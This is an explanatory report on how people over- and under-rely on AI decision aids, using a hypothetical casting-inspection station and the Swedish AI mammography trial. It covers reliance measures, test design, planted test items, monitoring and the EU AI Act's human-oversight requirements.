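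People underused the AI mainly because they were overconfident in their own information. In the researchers' model, correcting this overconfidence would add 1.7 points to accuracy, while correcting people's distrust of the AI would add only 0.1. In earlier work involving Agarwal, however, professional radiologists undervalued the AI's information but did not overrate their own. Casting inspectors might resemble either group, so training designed for one problem could fail to correct the other.

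Using a computer to combine people's judgements with the AI's would have gained little here. The best formula the researchers found for this was right 75.3% of the time, about the same as the best arrangement in the table.

An update from August 2026 estimates how accurate decisions would be with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model with web access. The model alone was right 86.4% of the time. If people saw its probabilities but decided every statement themselves, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. If they decided only the statements on which they were expected to do better than the model, which make up 13.9% of the total, accuracy would be 86.7%. These estimates assume that people would respond to the new model's probabilities as they did to GPT-4o's.

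One problem with sending people the uncertain cases is that the AI is often wrong on them, and people may follow it anyway. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) examined cases where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower. When the AI was wrong, raters who saw its judgement and reasoning did worse than raters without help, whether or not they also saw its confidence.

Seeing the AI's uncertain answers can still help people overall. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on 122 low-confidence items, of which the AI got 46 right. Showing people the AI's top two answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 points on the items it got right and by a non-significant 5.3 points on the others. Averaged across all 122 items, the gain was about ten points, although people who saw the AI's wrong answers adopted them more than half the time.

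### Costly misses and rare defects

Agarwal and colleagues counted both kinds of error equally. If the station copied their range of 33% to 69%, it would automatically pass all 470 castings with low-confidence flags and the 9,415 without a flag. Thirty defective castings would leave the factory without an inspector seeing them. The inspector would see only the 115 castings with high-confidence flags, although the station should re-inspect those whatever the inspector thinks.

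Agarwal and colleagues point out that the method can use costs instead of accuracy. The example below gives the total cost of three options for each group of castings. It assumes that re-inspection finds every defect, that the inspector's time costs nothing, and that, as before, an inspector judging by eye misses 20% of defects and rejects 10% of sound castings.

| System's output | Pass all | Re-inspect all | Re-inspect only those that look defective |
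|---|---|---|---|
| High-confidence flag | 1,400,000 | 9,000 | 281,000 |
| Low-confidence flag | 400,000 | 90,000 | 89,000 |
| No flag | 200,000 | 1,881,000 | 228,000 |

Letting an inspector override high-confidence flags costs 272,000 more than re-inspecting all of those castings, because the inspector would pass 14 defective ones. For low-confidence flags, the two options cost almost the same, and counting the inspector's time would make automatic re-inspection cheaper.

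An inspector who knew that defects were very rare among the unflagged castings could reject only those with strong signs of a defect, which might make checking them cheaper than passing them all. With the same d′ of 2.12 and the best criterion for these costs, the inspector would catch about five of the ten defects and reject about 160 sound castings. The total cost would fall to about 132,000, and checking would be worthwhile if the inspector's time cost less than about 7 per casting.

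This estimate assumes that the inspector's errors are unrelated to the system's. If the ten unflagged defects are pores behind thick metal, the inspector will probably miss most of them too, and the check will save less.

Automatic clearance also depends on the defect rate among unflagged castings, which is hard to verify. Even without the stricter criterion, checking by eye becomes cheaper than passing everything once that rate exceeds about 0.12%, and the station's figure is 0.11%. As calculated earlier, cutting open 500 unflagged castings and finding no defects would not rule out a rate of 0.6%, so it could not show whether automatic clearance saves money.

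If clearance let only flagged castings reach the inspection screen, 15% of them would be defective instead of 1%, which might reduce inspectors' tendency to miss defects when they are rare. But inspectors would also know that every casting they saw had been flagged, even if the screen hid the system's confidence. Castings with a new kind of defect that the system never flagged would reach customers uninspected.

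### The Swedish mammography trial

The randomised trial of about 106,000 Swedish women tested routing by AI score in a setting where targets are rare. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* that, in the AI group, one radiologist read examinations with Transpara risk scores of 1–9 and two read those with a score of 10.

Radiologists in the AI group saw the risk score from the start, both in their list of cases and beside the image. For scores of 8–10, the system also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists were supposed to turn the marks on only after reading the image without them.

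The researchers wanted the visible score to influence radiologists. They expected radiologists to raise fewer false alarms when they knew that cancer was unlikely, and to miss fewer cancers when they knew that it was more likely. Hernström and colleagues call this a "beneficial bias". In terms of the cost threshold, a radiologist should need less visible evidence to recall a woman whose risk is already high.

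| Result | AI-supported screening | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Later cancers per 1,000 women, before the next screening or within two years | 1.55 | 1.76 |

AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. In the final results from Gommers and colleagues, later cancers were 12% less common in the AI group, with a plausible range from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial therefore established that AI support was not much worse on this measure, but not that it was better. The researchers counted readings and did not measure how much time radiologists saved.

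Routing is one of several reasons the trial cannot isolate the effect of the displayed score. The AI also sorted the cases into separate lists and marked suspicious areas. Radiologists had instructions to recall women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They also knew which group each examination belonged to. Isolating the score's effect would require two groups with the same routing, marks and instructions, where only one group's radiologists could see the score.

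Hiding the score from the first readers can also work. In ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, two radiologists read each examination without seeing the AI's results. An examination with a high enough AI score went to a group discussion even if neither radiologist had selected it. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, this arrangement did better than two radiologists without AI. The improvement could not have come from the score influencing the radiologists' first judgement.

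Hernström and colleagues report that two earlier studies with different arrangements found only 4–5% more cancers. They suggest that radiologists' access to scores and marks might help explain the larger gain in their trial, but differences in the software might too.

Radiologists often overrode high risk scores. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues report interim results for the first 80,000 women. Radiologists recalled women after 189 of the 490 examinations in the top 1% of risk, and 136 of those women had cancer. They made no recall after the other 301, despite the instruction to recall all but obvious false alarms. Some of the women not recalled may have been diagnosed with cancer later, so the interim results do not show how many of these decisions were right.

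The interim results also help to show what automatic clearance would involve:

| Risk score | Examinations | Radiologists per examination | Cancers found | Cancers found per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | One | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | One | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 2,875 | Two | 208 | 72 |

Automatically clearing cases scored 1–7 would have removed about two-thirds of the AI group's remaining readings and missed six of the 244 cancers found at screening. However, the table includes only cancers found by radiologists, who knew when a score was low. That knowledge was meant to reduce false alarms, but it could also have led them to overlook some cancers.

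Larsen and colleagues' Norwegian data suggest that more cancers were present. Their rate for scores of 1–7 with the same version of Transpara was 1.2 per 1,000, about six times the Swedish rate. But the Norwegian rate includes cancers diagnosed later, some of which may have been invisible or absent at screening.

*Deep Learning in Breast Cancer Imaging* describes an earlier retrospective study by Dembrower and colleagues of using software to clear women without a radiologist reading their images. It used images from 547 women with cancer and 6,817 without. The researchers concluded that software could clear many women without missing any cancer that radiologists would have detected. But radiologists had read every image, so the study could not test how such a programme would work in practice.

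Gommers says in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) that the Swedish results do not support replacing radiologists, because at least one still read every examination. At the invented station, a cautious approach would be to re-inspect all 585 flagged castings and have one inspector look briefly at each unflagged one. Before clearing unflagged castings automatically, if legal requirements for human oversight allowed it, engineers would need to cut open thousands of them to check the defect rate. They would also have to keep testing a random sample afterwards, because inspectors would no longer be looking for defects the system had missed.

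## Testing whether inspectors rely on the system appropriately

Cutting castings open shows how often the system is wrong, but not how inspectors respond when it is. An inspector who passes a defective casting that the system cleared may have trusted the system or overlooked the defect independently. To tell these causes apart, the station has to record the inspector's judgement before showing the system's advice.

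### A test in four steps

The test uses archived X-rays of castings whose true condition the engineers know, together with the system's real output for each one.

1. The inspector examines the X-ray without any advice and records a first judgement, "defective" or "sound".
2. The screen shows the system's call and stated confidence exactly as it would in production.
3. The inspector records a final judgement.
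4. The engineers compare both judgements and the system's call with the casting's true condition.

Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 asked people for their own answer before showing them the AI's. But 20 of the 22 tested laypeople or online workers, so a station needs to test its own inspectors.

The first judgement, the system's call and the final judgement can each be right or wrong, which gives eight possible patterns. These four reveal the most about the system's influence:

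| First judgement | System's call | Final judgement | What the inspector did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Accepted a useful correction |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Rejected a useful correction (under-reliance) |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Gave up a right answer (over-reliance) |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Kept a right answer |

### Formulas for over-reliance and under-reliance

The simplest measures need only the final judgement:

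over-reliance rate = wrong calls the inspector accepted / all wrong calls

under-reliance rate = right calls the inspector rejected / all right calls

These rates can make it look as if the system influenced the inspector when it did not. The inspector at the invented station misses 20% of defective castings when working alone. If the system wrongly cleared 100 defective castings and did not influence the inspector, the inspector would still pass about 20 of them. The over-reliance rate would be about 20%, the same as if the system had led the inspector to change 20 correct judgments.

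Two stricter measures count only the cases where the first judgement and the system's call disagreed:

harmful-switch rate = right answers given up / cases where the inspector was first right and the system wrong

missed-correction rate = corrections rejected / cases where the inspector was first wrong and the system right

Two measures common in recent research are *relative self-reliance*, which is 1 minus the harmful-switch rate, and *relative AI reliance*, which is 1 minus the missed-correction rate. *Stuck on Suggestions* traces the idea of counting the right answers people give up for wrong advice to a 2012 review by Goddard and colleagues.

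Fregosi and colleagues used odds instead, in the puzzle experiment described earlier. If a pattern occurs n times in N judgements, its odds are n / (N − n). The two measures are

automation bias = odds of giving up a right answer / odds of keeping one when the system is wrong

conservatism bias = odds of rejecting a correction / odds of accepting one

In *Under what influence*, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026) call the second measure "self-anchoring bias". They see no significant sign of automation bias when the first measure is close to or below 1. That is a lenient standard for inspection, because a value of 1 means the inspector gave up half of the right answers that the system contradicted.

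### A worked example by confidence band

Suppose the station's inspectors take the test with all the flags from 20,000 archived castings, so the mix of right and wrong flags is the same as in production. As in earlier illustrations, they first reject 80% of defective castings and 10% of sound ones. When they first accept a flagged casting, they change their answer to reject for 60% of high-confidence flags and 10% of low-confidence ones. When they first reject it, they keep their answer.

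| Result | High-confidence flags | Low-confidence flags |
|---|---|---|
| Right flags | 140 | 40 |
| Wrong flags | 90 | 900 |
| Corrections accepted | 17 | 1 |
| Corrections rejected | 11 | 7 |
| Right answers given up | 49 | 81 |
| Right answers kept | 32 | 729 |
| Over-reliance rate | 64% | 19% |
| Under-reliance rate | 8% | 18% |
| Harmful-switch rate | 60% | 10% |
| Missed-correction rate | 39% | 88% |
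| Automation bias | 1.7 | 0.03 |
| Conservatism bias | 0.6 | 7.0 |

Under-reliance on high-confidence flags costs the station more than over-reliance, even though the inspectors seem to rely on these flags far too much. At the costs used earlier, the inspectors caused 9,800 in needless re-inspections by giving up 49 right answers, and 220,000 in released defective castings by rejecting 11 corrections. The cheapest policy is to re-inspect every casting with a high-confidence flag, which would give an over-reliance rate of 100% in that band. Engineers should therefore use the costs of the errors to set a target for each band before they run the test.

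The inspectors also changed their answers to match high-confidence flags about 60% of the time, whether the flags were right or wrong. They switched much less often for low-confidence flags, so they were using the confidence label, but looking at the casting again did not help them tell right flags from wrong ones within the same confidence band.

The conservatism bias of 7.0 for low-confidence flags depends on only eight castings. If the inspectors had accepted two corrections instead of one, the bias would have been 3.0. Adding cases where the system was right gives almost no information about how people respond when it is wrong, although Campagner and colleagues argue that the odds-based measures are more precise because they use all N judgements.

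### Why trust ratings and agreement rates mislead

A questionnaire about trust is much easier to run than this test, but it measures attitude rather than behaviour. Raees and Papangelis point out that people may trust a system highly because it tends to agree with them, or rely on one they distrust because they have little choice. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, students who noticed that an AI was often wrong still let it persuade them.

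Agreement rates are no better. Campagner and colleagues analysed four studies in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw an AI's advice and then gave a final diagnosis:

| Images or recordings | Final agreement with the AI | Fall in the odds of an error after advice | Conservatism bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endoscopy videos | 81% | 17% | 1.90 |
| Spine X-rays | 72% | 50% | 0.20 |
| Heart tracings | 79% | 38% | 0.96 |
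| Knee MRI scans | 71% | 6% | 6.94 |

Clinicians agreed with the AI about equally often on spine X-rays and knee scans, but its advice helped them far more with the X-rays. On the knee scans, 12 radiologists were right 79% of the time alone, and the simulated AI was right 80% of the time. Two independent judges with those accuracies would agree on about 67% of yes/no questions, so an agreement rate of 71% is little evidence that the AI influenced the radiologists. They changed only 6% of their answers.

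The X-ray result is much less certain, because only seven orthopaedists took part and each judged 12 images. They saw a heatmap along with the AI's diagnosis, so the diagnosis alone might have helped them less.

Stated confidence needs a similar check, because it can change a decision only when the inspector and the system disagree. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, 23 experienced quiz players worked in teams that gave their own answers before seeing those of two AI systems. When the players and the AI disagreed, choosing an answer by the AI's stated confidence was hardly better than chance. Engineers should therefore calculate the AUROC of the confidence labels separately for disagreements. At the invented station, this AUROC would still be 0.84, but only because the example assumes the inspector's errors are unrelated to the system's.

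### How many cases a test needs

Production records cannot replace the test. They usually contain no first judgement, and nobody knows the true condition of most castings that the station ships. The most important cases are also rare:

| Type of call | Number per 10,000 castings | Castings needed for 100 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Defect the system missed | 10 | 100,000 |
| Right low-confidence flag | 20 | 50,000 |
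| Wrong high-confidence flag | 45 | About 22,000 |
| Right high-confidence flag | 70 | About 14,000 |
| Wrong low-confidence flag | 450 | About 2,200 |

Even 100 cases give only a rough estimate. The 95% margin of error for a rate p measured on n cases is approximately

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

If inspectors accept 20 of 100 wrong calls, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points, so the true over-reliance rate could plausibly be from 12% to 28%. Halving that margin takes four times as many cases. The station would need about 200 wrong calls with the old display and 200 with the new one to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 20% to 10%.

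The formula assumes that the judgements are independent, but one inspector's judgements tend to resemble each other. If ten inspectors each judge ten wrong calls, the effective number of cases is

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where m is the number of cases per inspector and ρ is the correlation between judgements by the same inspector. With an illustrative ρ of 0.1, the 100 judgements are worth only about 53 independent ones, and the margin grows to 11 points. Adding inspectors therefore helps more than giving the same inspectors more castings.

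### Planted test items

The station could add X-rays of castings with known defects to the normal workflow instead of waiting for rare cases. Airports do this with the pictures of threats mentioned earlier, a method called threat image projection (TIP). *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) describes two versions. For cabin bags, software inserts the picture at a random position in the X-ray of a passenger's bag. For hold luggage, which screeners often examine far from the passengers, it can show an X-ray of a whole bag that isn't there.

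If the screener reports the threat in time, a message confirms that it was a planted image. If not, a message says that the screener missed one. Screeners also get a message when they raise an alarm on a bag without a planted threat.

It can take months to get a reliable score for one screener. Hofer and Schwaninger compared screeners' hit rates, the share of planted threats they found, on odd and even days, since a good measure should give each person a similar score on both. Among 74 hold-luggage screeners, the correlation was 0.70 after one month and above 0.9 after six. Among 333 cabin-bag screeners, it was only 0.33 after seven months. Nearly all the cabin screeners found most of the threats, so their scores differed little. The threats were also placed at random positions, which made some much harder to see than others.

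Tests also need to measure false alarms. In the hold-luggage study, half the planted images were harmless, so the researchers could calculate false-alarm rates. The cabin software did not record when screeners correctly passed a bag, and it counted real threats they found in the same category as false alarms.

These studies measured how well screeners detect threats, not whether they rely too much on an AI. To test reliance, the invented station would have to show each planted X-ray with the system's real call and confidence. The best images for testing whether inspectors rely too much on "clear" calls would be X-rays of castings with actual defects that the system missed, because an artificial pore drawn into an X-ray might be unusually easy or hard for the system to detect. The station would also need to plant X-rays of sound castings. It would have to tell inspectors afterwards which images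 were tests, so that nobody scraps the wrong casting.

### How planted items change what inspectors expect

Planting defective castings makes defects more common, which can make inspectors more willing to report them. The cabin-bag study used one planted image for every 50 bags. At that rate, the station would add 200 defective castings to every 10,000 real ones, and the share of defective castings would rise from 1% to 2.9%.

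Suppose an inspector's criterion is 0.72 without planted items, so the inspector misses 37% of defects. If planted items triple the odds of a defect, the criterion should fall by ln(3) / 2.12, or about 0.5, according to the formula for the best criterion. The inspector would then miss about 20%. A supervisor might conclude that the inspector normally misses 20%, even though the planted items caused much of the improvement.

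The effect on trust in "clear" calls could be even larger. If the system missed all 200 planted defects, about 2.2% of unflagged castings would be defective, 20 times the normal share. Inspectors who noticed this would rely on "clear" calls less than usual, so the test would underestimate over-reliance.

Planting one defective casting per 1,000 would raise the share of defects only from 1% to 1.1%. But collecting 100 planted cases would take 100,000 castings, as many as collecting 100 natural misses. The engineers would at least know that each planted casting was defective.

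The station could also keep planting defects at the higher rate permanently. Test results would then reflect the inspectors' normal working conditions, and seeing defects more often might help inspectors find real ones. They would probably also raise more false alarms.

### What to monitor in service

After the test, engineers can track how often inspectors override flags in each confidence band. If inspectors behave as they did in the worked example, they will override about 22 of the 115 high-confidence flags per 10,000 castings (19%) and 368 of the 470 low-confidence ones (78%). Similar override rates in both bands would suggest that inspectors were ignoring the confidence labels, and rates near zero in both would suggest that they had stopped judging the castings for themselves.

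With 115 high-confidence flags, chance alone can easily move the override rate by seven points in either direction, so small changes mean little. Engineers should also watch how often inspectors reject unflagged castings, because a fall might mean that inspectors are relying more on the system when it doesn't flag a casting.

An override rate does not show whether the overrides were right. About six of the 22 castings with overridden high-confidence flags would be defective, compared with about four of the 368 with overridden low-confidence flags. A second scan of the 22 would therefore find more than half of the flagged defects that inspectors would otherwise release. The station could scan a random sample of the 368.

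The same scans help check calibration. About 70 of the 115 high-confidence flags should be right, and a count below 60 or above 80 would be a reason to investigate. As with feedback to inspectors, the count has to include the castings inspectors passed.

A model update can change the override rate even if inspectors behave exactly as before. In the earlier example, an update labelled 300 flags high-confidence, but only 80 of them were right. The override rate for that band would rise from 19% to 29% because more of the flagged castings looked sound. A supervisor might think inspectors had become less trusting of the system, when the label had become less accurate. Before installing an update, engineers should run both versions on the same archived castings and compare the share of flags that are right in each band. They should then repeat the four-step test with X-rays that the inspectors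 have not seen.

Production monitoring could also record some of the inspectors' judgements before they see the system's flag. For example, the screen could hide the flag on one casting in 50 until the inspector has given an answer. This would show how often the system changes inspectors' minds, although answering first may itself change how they search.

### Evidence on training and warnings

Warning people that an aid makes mistakes does not necessarily reduce over-reliance. Kunar and Watson (2023), in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, describe three experiments, each with 40 people without medical training. Participants looked for tumours in mammograms, with red boxes that were right and wrong as often as in the timing experiments described earlier.

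In the first experiment, half the participants read that the boxes greatly help people find cancers. The others read that the boxes could cause them to miss a cancer if used incorrectly. This mild warning made no significant difference to misses or false alarms.

The second experiment used stronger messages. One group read that the boxes were often incorrect and should be ignored, while the other read that the boxes should be used. People who read the warning missed fewer cancers when the box was in the wrong place (p = 0.04) and raised fewer false alarms when a box marked a harmless area (p = 0.03). They did not miss significantly more cancers when the box was right.

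Half the images in that experiment contained a cancer. When Kunar and Watson lowered the share to 10% in the third experiment, the strong warning still reduced false alarms but no longer reduced misses. Neither strong warning eliminated over-reliance.

The third result is the most relevant to the invented station, where defects are even rarer and a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm. A warning that prevented only false alarms would do little for safety there. The experiments also had no group with neutral instructions, so part of the difference may have come from encouraging the other group to use the boxes. And a station that buys an aid can't reasonably tell inspectors to ignore it.

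Warnings can also cause under-reliance. In the city-photograph experiments, people who knew that an AI was overconfident switched to its right answers less often. Before and after any warning or training, a station should therefore measure how often inspectors keep a wrong answer when the system is right, as well as how often they give up a right answer for the system's wrong one.

Evidence about professional training is less direct. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) suggests that training might explain why cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, were better calibrated in their use of AI advice than the general public, but the study did not test this. It also cites a review by Romeo and Conti (2025), which found that the most effective measures against automation bias encourage people to question the AI's output and verify it independently. The *International AI Safety Report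 2026* (2026) recommends helping users form accurate expectations of a system's performance. It adds that automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for their decisions, so training that works in one workplace may not work in another.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026, the people overseeing such a system must be able to:

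- understand its capacities and limitations
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- override or disregard its output
- stop the system safely

These duties apply "as appropriate and proportionate". The article does not require a system to state its confidence, and it sets no confidence threshold, limit on calibration error or acceptable rate of over-reliance. It also does not require this kind of test, although the results could help a company show that its inspectors understand the system's output.

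*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the duty to make people aware of automation bias will be hard to enforce. It also argues that the Act focuses too much on the companies that provide AI systems, when the system's design and the conditions of use can cause the bias too. Another problem is that, in Kunar and Watson's experiments, people who had read a mild warning relied on the boxes as much as those who had not.

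The high-risk rules do not apply yet. An amending law, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products covered by Annex I. By October 2026, only one of the technical standards that would help companies show compliance with these rules had appeared, and it concerns quality management.

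An AI system that inspects castings is not automatically high-risk, but it could qualify, for example, as a safety component of a regulated product. Whether it qualifies is less settled if it is part of a factory machine, because the amending law moved machinery to a different section of Annex I. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes this as a "sectoral approach", intended to avoid overlap between the AI Act and the EU's machinery regulation. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, the detailed AI requirements for machinery will come from a further act that the EU has not yet adopted. Until then, manufacturers may use the relevant standards or specifications under the AI Act to show that they comply.
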